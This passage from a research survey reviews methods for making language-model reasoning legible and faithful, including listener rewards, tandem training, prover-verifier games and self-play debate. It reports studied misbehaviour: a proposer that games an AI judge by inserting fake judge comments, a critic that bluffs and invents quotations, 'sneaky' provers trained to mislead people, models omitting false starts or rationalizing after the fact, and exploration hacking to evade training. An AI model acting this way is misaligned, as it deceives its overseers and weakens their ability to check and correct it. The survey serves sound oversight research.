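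The second training stage may undo some of the first stage's effect. When the reasoning points to a wrong answer, a loss computed only on the answer still trains the model to give the right one, which weakens the link between reasoning and answer. That would explain why the full method gained less than training with the listeners' reward alone on both tests of whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

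Variety among the listeners seems to matter. When the listeners were three copies of the speaker, accuracy was about the same, but most of the gain in hint attribution disappeared on the two test sets compared. Copies of one model may share habits that let them follow a text other readers would find obscure. With a single listener chosen at random, accuracy fell below its starting level.

### Handing over in mid-sentence

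In tandem training, the second reader also helps write the solution. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, call a strong model's solution intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker one can take over at random points without causing failure. During training, the strong model (the senior) and a frozen weaker one (the junior) write each solution together, and a coin flip before each word decides which model writes it. The reward depends on whether the joint answer is right.

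In one experiment, the senior had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the junior did not use. The share of the senior's solutions containing the notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates, although nobody had specified which habits it should drop. Its accuracy stayed above the junior's.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to longer reasoning on competition mathematics. They worry that capable models drift into private styles, and cite GPT-6 Astra, which has planned game moves in an algebraic shorthand it invented. The senior and junior models both started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and they trained only the senior. They kept handovers at the word level because a senior that handed over only at the end of a sentence could keep control by never ending one.

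They then tested each trained model by having it take turns with the junior, one reasoning step at a time. The score is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right.

| Training | Alone | With the junior | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The senior's words also became easier for the junior to predict. A penalty for diverging from the junior's word probabilities did not achieve the same result. A weak penalty changed little, and a strong one lowered accuracy by more than five points.

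Jiao and colleagues warn that success under handover does not prove that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The two may divide the work, the senior may repair the junior's errors, or the junior may partly solve the problem alone. Jiao and colleagues did not test for faithfulness with cues or damaged reasoning. A senior that has to build on another model's words might come to depend more on the text in front of it, but this is a guess.

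### Why a listener reaches the same answer

The same doubt applies to REMUL. A listener can match the speaker because it copied a stated answer, because the partial reasoning helped, or because it could solve the problem anyway. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by giving models increasingly long portions of another model's chain of thought.

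On competition mathematics, when the receiving model had to answer at once, 94.5% of its first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. When it could keep reasoning, as REMUL's listeners can, 88.1% came before that point. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement on problems like these. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the receivers' own ability played a larger part, and their scores differed even before they had seen any of the text.

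If REMUL's listeners can solve a question unaided, the speaker earns reward for matching their answer, whatever reasoning it wrote. Sivakumaran and colleagues could correct for this by also scoring the listeners without the speaker's reasoning and subtracting that score, as Hase and Potts do with their simulator.

A speaker could also game the reward by stating its answer first. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) addresses this problem for a related measure, which scores a chain of thought by how often weak models reach the right answer from part of it. The paper adds a second score for how evenly the weak models' first successes are spread along the text. This score is low if the answer comes at the start. REMUL has no such safeguard, but its early-answering scores rose, and they should have fallen if the speaker had learned to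 state its answer in the first line.

Their results also suggest a reason to train for this property, which is that accurate models may not have it otherwise. Of the twelve models they compared, gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for how much its partial reasoning helped weak models. Accurate models did not always rank low, however, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helping.

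Text that does guide the listener may guide it to a wrong answer. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed explicit answers from chains of thought about medical calculations and gave the rest to several models. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%, but sometimes they agreed on the same wrong answer. Pal and colleagues describe their measure as related to faithfulness but distinct from it. In a study with 15 people, the chains of thought that produced more agreement also got better ratings for clarity, so the measure may partly capture plausibility.

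The listeners' reward may penalize some truthful reasoning. Suppose the speaker spends the first third of its reasoning on option A, finds a mistake and switches to B. A listener that sees only the first quarter may answer A, which lowers the speaker's reward. The speaker could avoid this penalty by leaving out the false start. After REMUL, Qwen3-14B's use of phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" fell from 4.4 per chain of thought to 3.7 on one test set. Sivakumaran and colleagues interpret this as more direct reasoning. They may be right, but the number would also fall if the model still made false starts and stopped reporting them.

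### Helpful and sneaky provers

Cooperative listeners have no reason to distrust the speaker. A prover-verifier game adds one. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, took the idea from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. In their game, the verifier earns its reward by answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover always argues for "yes". They want the verifier to have two properties:

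- **Completeness:** when the right answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier of it.
- **Soundness:** when the right answer is "no", no prover can convince the verifier otherwise.

Anil and colleagues show that the outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, and the prover responds as well as it can, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, assuming the verifier is capable of such a protocol.

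In one of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign. It could inspect only part of the image, so the prover learned to send coordinates. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier learned to reject it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. Every "yes" the verifier gave was still correct, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was wrong every time it said "yes" under attack.

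In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to language models solving grade-school mathematics. They first trained a prover only to get answers right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

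In their game, one model plays two provers, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that do. Each round begins by training a much smaller verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the group, the reward is

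R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role

R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not

R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A helpful prover earns 0.8 for a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for an incorrect solution with the same score. It earns −1 for a correct solution that scores below average, so the reward puts being convincing ahead of being right. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

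With the first reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors, and the errors became subtler. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the starting model's solutions and more often correct. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, so the game also produces a model practised at misleading people, although that part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

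Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, reaching about 60% against 80%, a loss called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that part of this loss arises because the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its proof. They propose leaving the working alone and training a second model to turn it into a proof. They add that direct pressure on the chain of thought might also teach a model to hide its intentions.

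### Separating the solver from the translator

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes such a system, built from three models. A solver is trained only to get answers right and is then frozen. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so they are easier to check, and a small verifier judges whether the rewritten solutions are correct. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one.

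Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer is the same as the solver's. Their theorem concerns the game in which the verifier commits first. It states that the players are in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts the translation whenever that answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every text that ends in an incorrect answer.

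The solver can be wrong without breaking any of these conditions, which is how the game separates being correct from being checkable.

However, the theorem does not limit the verifier's ability. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would need to look only at the last line, so the translator could write only "Answer: 168" and all three conditions would still hold. Training therefore pushes the translator to write a useful proof only if the verifier is too weak to solve the problems itself.

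In the experiment, the translator's answer matched the solver's on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems. The translator was right 56.9% of the time and the solver 57.0%, so there was almost no legibility tax. A version of the older game reached only 22.3%.

Both comparisons are less impressive than they look. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a 99.8% match mostly shows that the model can copy. The 22.3% figure comes from Kim and Lee's own adaptation of the older game, which used different models and a different training algorithm. Their prover scored much further below their solver than the original prover did below its counterpart. They acknowledge that it might have done better if it had been able to reason privately before writing its proof.

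They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their examples suggests that training made them harder to check. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver has to find the total. It calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then adds 42 to get 168. The untrained translator keeps both steps. After eight rounds of training, the translation calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation is nearly identical but ends with 126, which follows better from the step it shows. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which translation is correct.

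### Checkable reasoning can still be unfaithful

Suppose the solver answers the physics question with B because the user favours B, and the translator then writes the textbook derivation of B. The derivation is faithful by Kim and Lee's definition because it gives the same answer as the solver, and a good verifier should accept it if B is correct. But it does not describe how the solver reached its answer. The translator writes its justification after the solver has chosen, so nothing in the game discourages post-hoc rationalization.

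Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call a solution legible if a reader can verify whether it is correct, regardless of how the prover reasoned. That may be enough for a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Legibility is much less useful for a loan decision or a medical recommendation, where a reader often cannot check the answer and wants to know what influenced it.

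REMUL's reward has the same gap. The textbook derivation of B would lead all three listeners to B and could earn 9 points. The simulator in Counterfactual Simulation Training instead has to predict the speaker's answer to a changed question. If the change removed the user's remark, the simulator would use the derivation to predict B again and be wrong. A listener finishes the original question, so its answer can show that the text leads to B but not that the text produced the speaker's answer.

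Some of REMUL's other measures partly fill the gap because they test the speaker itself. The inserted-mistake test is the most direct, because it gives evidence that the speaker's reasoning helps cause its answer. The average score on this test rose from 0.70 to 0.73 with the full method, and the early-answering score also rose.

The score may have risen for another reason. Catching an inserted mistake lowers the score, and REMUL made the speaker reconsider less often. More mistakes may therefore have reached the answer even if the speaker's normal use of its reasoning had not changed. Sivakumaran and colleagues could check this by comparing how often the speaker notices inserted mistakes before and after training.

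Neither test would catch a derivation that the user's remark slanted from the start. Hint attribution is REMUL's only measure of whether the model admits the influence, and it is also the one that relies on a list of phrases. A stronger test would use wrong hints, have a judge decide whether the reasoning credits the hint for the answer, and count the cases where the model credits a hint that did not influence it.

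The decoupled game may still help with faithfulness indirectly. The verifier's score affects only the translation, so a developer can give users readable proofs without training the solver's chain of thought to satisfy the verifier, and a monitor can read the original. However, Kirchner and colleagues found that training for correct answers alone could make the original unintelligible.

A verifier also judges one solution at a time, without an opponent to point out omissions. If the derivation of B never mentions the user's remark, nothing leads the verifier to consider it, whereas a debate opponent could win by bringing it up.

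## Self-play debate as a training procedure

In self-play debate, two copies of a model argue before a judge, so the judge has a rival model's help in evaluating a solution. Each copy is rewarded for winning, and training makes the winning moves more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this procedure in *AI safety via debate* for questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The debate provides the reward for training, so a user can ask the finished model a question and take its first answer without a debate.

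### Why a lie might be hard to defend

In the original game, two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

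One of their examples, counting primes, shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose a debater claims there are 26. It must then split the total between the two halves of the range, perhaps claiming 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Its opponent knows that the upper half contains only 10 and challenges that count. The first debater then has to split that half in the same way, and each time at least one of the two new counts must be wrong. After about seven splits, the false claim is about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. A judge who couldn't have counted all the primes can check that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

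In the general theory, the judge H is a quick procedure that accepts or rejects a finished debate about a question q. If both debaters play perfectly, the first one wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = accept

In words, the first debater can open with a statement x₀ and, whatever the opponent replies, answer with a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues show that a judge of such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks a single written solution can settle only problems in NP, which computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

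In their own, much simpler experiment, two debaters disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Perfect play is a strong assumption. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would prevail in every Nash equilibrium of the game, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hoped that self-play training would find such a state and stay near it. But they recognized that training could fail to do so if both debaters became honest, forgot how to answer lies, and then lost to the next lie.

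### One round of training

Recent experiments mostly use an asymmetric version of the game, in which one copy of the model proposes a solution, the other criticizes it and the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest of these experiments. In its version, a debate about the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" might go through these steps.

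1. **Proposal.** The proposer reasons in private, then writes a visible solution. It adds 33 multiples of 3 to 20 multiples of 5 and answers 53.
2. **Critique.** The critic reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique. It points out that the proposer counted 15, 30 and four other numbers twice, so the answer should be 47.
3. **Decision.** A smaller model, which training never changes, reads the question, the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently.
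4. **Reward.** If two of the eight votes accept the answer, the proposer earns 0.25 and the critic 0.75. Training then updates the single set of weights that plays both roles.

If r is the share of votes for the proposer, the texts are treated as follows.

| Text | Opponent reads it | Judge reads it | Reward for its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's private reasoning | No | No | r |
| Proposer's solution | Yes | Yes | r |
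| Critic's private reasoning | No | No | 1 − r |
| Critique | Only if there is a rebuttal | Yes | 1 − r |

The reward doesn't use an answer key. But the private reasoning is still trained with something very like an outcome reward, because no player reads it and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a winning text.

Some versions of this game add a rebuttal by the proposer, have both sides speak at the same time, assign each side an answer to defend, or let the critic agree with the proposer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. Multi-agent debate, in which several models exchange and revise answers at run time, is a different technique that usually involves neither a judge nor training.

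### Better debaters, more accurate judges

In an early attempt, Anthropic (2023) combined self-play with a judge trained on questions whose answers the researchers knew. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that this attempt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and presents the first positive result.

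Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated questions about short stories. One copy defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. At each turn, the model in training wrote two versions of its speech. Each version's score was the judge's expected confidence in that model's side at the end of the debate, and training favoured the higher-scoring version.

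After the debater was trained, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training a consultant produced no such gain, even though the consultant became more persuasive. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. Debaters that did well with the fine-tuned judge also did well with a GPT-4o judge that had not been fine-tuned (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned some of the fine-tuned judge's quirks.

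Rebuttal added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with a debate and 68% with one consultant. When it read two consultants side by side, one arguing for each answer and neither seeing the other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. Reading both sides therefore accounts for seven of the nine percentage points that debate gained over one consultant.

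One side always had to defend a wrong answer, so this experiment could test whether debate helps a judge, but not whether it teaches a model to answer correctly. The main training experiments of 2026 let the proposer choose its own answer.

### A critic that learned to bluff

In one of these, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition questions. After training, the proposer was more accurate than a model trained against the same judge without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the known answers. The comparison used only one random seed. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the experiment limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens.

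Meanwhile, in the version where each debater speaks twice, the judge began rejecting far more correct proposals after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal, even correct ones, in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the proposal in its first critique and then denounce it in its last statement, which the proposer could not answer. When Qwen3-30B itself served as the judge, rejections of correct proposals also rose, but more gradually.

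The proposer still improved, probably because its training compared each proposal with other attempts at the same problem. If the critic's attacks led the judge to accept only 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, correct proposals would still get more reward on average, so training would still favour them. The critic can therefore mislead the judge often without preventing the proposer from improving, as long as its attacks work better on wrong answers than on right ones. If the critic could get every proposal rejected, all the rewards would be equal and the proposer would learn nothing.

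### Less reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could stop the proposer from fooling the judge. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used the known answers only to measure progress. Their baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model scores each solution without a critic.

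They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a random one has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those along with 20 of the 25 incorrect ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.19 because it accepts nearly every solution.

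| Source of the reward | Proposer's peak accuracy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy and the judge's MCC both fall |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Its effect later in training matters more, because without a critic the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The proposer had learned to insert comments into its solutions as if it were the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not develop these tricks, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The two-point gain understates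 the value of a method that stays near its peak accuracy, because on a task with no answer key a developer cannot see when accuracy peaks and stop there.

The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking. Two other changes to the baseline, showing the judge two solutions to compare and making the proposer number its steps, did worse than the baseline.

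The critic pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also raised trivial objections to the wording of the problems. It often accepted solutions as correct early in training but rarely did by the end, even when prompted to confirm correct ones, because training rewarded only rejections.

These results depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words on the critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. In a shorter account, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably produce a hacked judge unless the rules restrain the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

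Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case available, and they point out that a developer would deploy only the proposer's first answer. But the same weights play both roles, so half of the training rewards the model for persuading a judge regardless of the truth. A developer would need to check whether this behaviour carries over to the model's ordinary answers.

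The proposer's rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge but helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal restored the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

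They also told the players to misbehave. A proposer instructed to give wrong answers started with much lower accuracy, but training raised it to a similar peak because solving the problems was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues say this is a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal.

### Which parts of a debate help

Running debates without any training takes less compute than training on them, and it can show which messages help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution and a second copy of the model agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. In the table, Elasky and colleagues score the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores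 for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict, and a perfect macro-F1 is 1.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
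| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b / 20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120b / 20b | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

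Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first message. Compared with the answer alone, it raised the score by 0.07 to 0.19 for the two frontier pairs and the larger Qwen pair, and changed it by less than 0.03 for the others. Later rebuttals changed the score by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows and lowered it by 0.05 in the other.

Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better with a full debate than with a solution and its author's defence (0.746 against 0.682), but it did just as well when it saw only the answer. The critic therefore only made up for the harm done by the one-sided defence.

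Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Even a judge that benefits from debate may rely heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong, though part of this gap is probably because critics err more often on harder questions. Such reliance would be risky in a zero-sum game. The critic in these tests was free to agree and had not learned to win, so it was closer to an honest second opinion than to an adversary.

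Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to approximate the effect of training by choosing among many samples. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, ideal play by both sides selects

a* = argmaxₐ min_c J(a, c)

The winning solution is the one the judge scores highest after seeing the most damaging critique of each. Suppose that before seeing any critiques, the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8. If the critiques lower the wrong solution's score to 0.3 and the right one's to 0.6, the right solution wins.

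On coding problems, selecting solutions more strictly by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, a form of reward hacking. Adding a critique removed this effect, but an ordinary critique worked about as well as the most damaging of ten. Rebuttals improved accuracy on code and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs in Lean. The main results covered only 28 problems, so a modest benefit from a stronger critic could have gone unnoticed.

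Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. In their preliminary training runs, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, or did worse. The two findings may be compatible, because a long training run gives the proposer time to learn tricks that work against a fixed critic on every problem, while choosing the best of a few dozen samples does not.

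The judge may also limit how much a critic can learn. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was correct or incorrect. The critic improved only slowly. A critic trained just to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, so the slow improvement was not due to a lack of ability. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy.

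### What the equilibrium guarantees assume

Besides persuading the judge with a bad argument, a proposer can win with an argument that nobody can check, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Suppose a false claim rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but it has to name the wrong step to win, and a guess has a 1% chance of being right. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

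Their protocol changes the honest side's task. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, too low to support the claim. The prover cannot show that any one probability is wrong, because it does not know where the flaw is either.

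Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove versions of the two properties sought in prover-verifier games:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator.
- **Soundness:** an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover does.

A suitable argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. An argument for a true claim is unstable if all 100 of its steps must hold, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% is enough to overturn the conclusion. An argument that a program works might be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional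 probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The proofs also assume an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds a nearly optimal response. The method for constructing a good estimator works only once the prover has stopped changing, but in self-play both players keep changing.

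### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on this protocol. The prover and estimator were separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, or 3 or 8 billion in further runs. They debated questions about long stories, and larger models such as GPT-5 mini judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator using its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth, and the prover using reinforcement learning.

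Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in the debate that Guan and Hou print, its probabilities were all close to 50%. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, so a ruling on the last subclaim gave almost no information about the first claim. Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into degenerate strategies. They argue that the cause is structural, because incentives that work at equilibrium may give gradient training no useful signal.

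The prover's output probabilities barely moved from those of the original model, so it had failed to learn a strategy rather than settled on a bad one. Small models, shallow debates and noisy rulings could explain that, and Guan and Hou list all three as limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments. The study shows only that good incentives are not enough when the models cannot yet play the game, and it provides little evidence about how a stronger model would fare.

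*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Earlier theory shows that the side with the true answer has a winning strategy when the debaters know how the judge decides. In training, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides from one verdict at a time. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which two debaters who each try to win never learn the right answers, while two who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating critic still raises objections, but chooses ones that steer the judge towards a correct verdict. Because these cases are constructed, they show that competition can prevent learning, but not that it usually does.

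Each error by the judge can also lead to several mistakes by the learner. For every constant d greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues find problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus a smaller term, so the learner's error rate approaches that of the labels. In debate, the learner's error rate may stay several times higher than the judge's, however long training lasts. A critic that misleads the judge is therefore more worrying than the judge's error rate alone suggests.

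Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs, written at Britain's AI Security Institute, concerns a slightly superhuman research agent working inside an AI company, and it makes four claims:

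1. Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. In this use, errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim assumes that people, or models that imitate them, reliably reward correct answers on the questions they end up judging, and that the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments. The first claim is threatened by exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out, and they do not think a strong safety case of this kind is currently possible. One test they suggest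 is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the proposer was not holding back.

Kenton and colleagues ran a related check by matching each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The critic stopped improving consistently after about a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%, with no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. Play had apparently settled, though not necessarily on either side's best strategy. The game also had a word limit, which kept training stable but prevented the critic from using its strongest known strategy. Without the limit, the critic won almost every time.

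## Does debate make reasoning more faithful?

Debate training could make a model's reasoning more faithful by pairing the model with an opponent that gains from exposing what the reasoning leaves out. This argument rests on four premises:

1. An opponent can detect that the stated reasons are not the real ones.
2. The judge rewards the opponent for exposing this.
3. Candour is an easier defence than a better cover story.
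4. The habit of candour carries over to reasoning outside debate, which no opponent reads.

No published study appears to have trained a model by debate and then measured whether its chain of thought became more faithful. Kenton and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they measured the accuracy of the proposer and the judge and left sycophancy and deception to future work. The evidence on each premise therefore comes from experiments designed to test other things.

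### Can an opponent detect the real reason?

In the physics example, the opponent sees the question, the user's remark and the textbook derivation of B. It can attack a faulty derivation, but if B is correct and every line is valid, the only sign that the remark influenced the answer is that the two match. In the earlier example of a confession template, 42 of 100 answers matched the cue, but the cue had caused only 16 of them. If an opponent accused the model of following the cue every time they matched, 62% of those accusations would be wrong.

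An opponent that shares the model's weights may do better, because it can test whether it would have answered B itself without the remark. If it matched the 82% hit rate and 9% false-alarm rate of Karvonen and colleagues' yes-or-no model, it would make about 15 accusations across the 42 matching answers, and about 13 would be right. Detection looks feasible, at least for planted cues. But that model learned from labels showing whether the cue had mattered, whereas an opponent in an ordinary debate learns only from the judge's verdicts.

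A more reliable method is to give the opponent the results of the cue test. If the opponent can see that the model answered C in seven of eight runs without the remark, it has little left to guess. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment didn't have this information.

### Does the judge reward the exposure?

Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so a true accusation that the proposer copied answer B from the user should fail whenever B is right. When B is wrong, the accusation might raise doubts, but the critic would do better to show where the derivation fails. The critic therefore has little reason to look for hidden influences.

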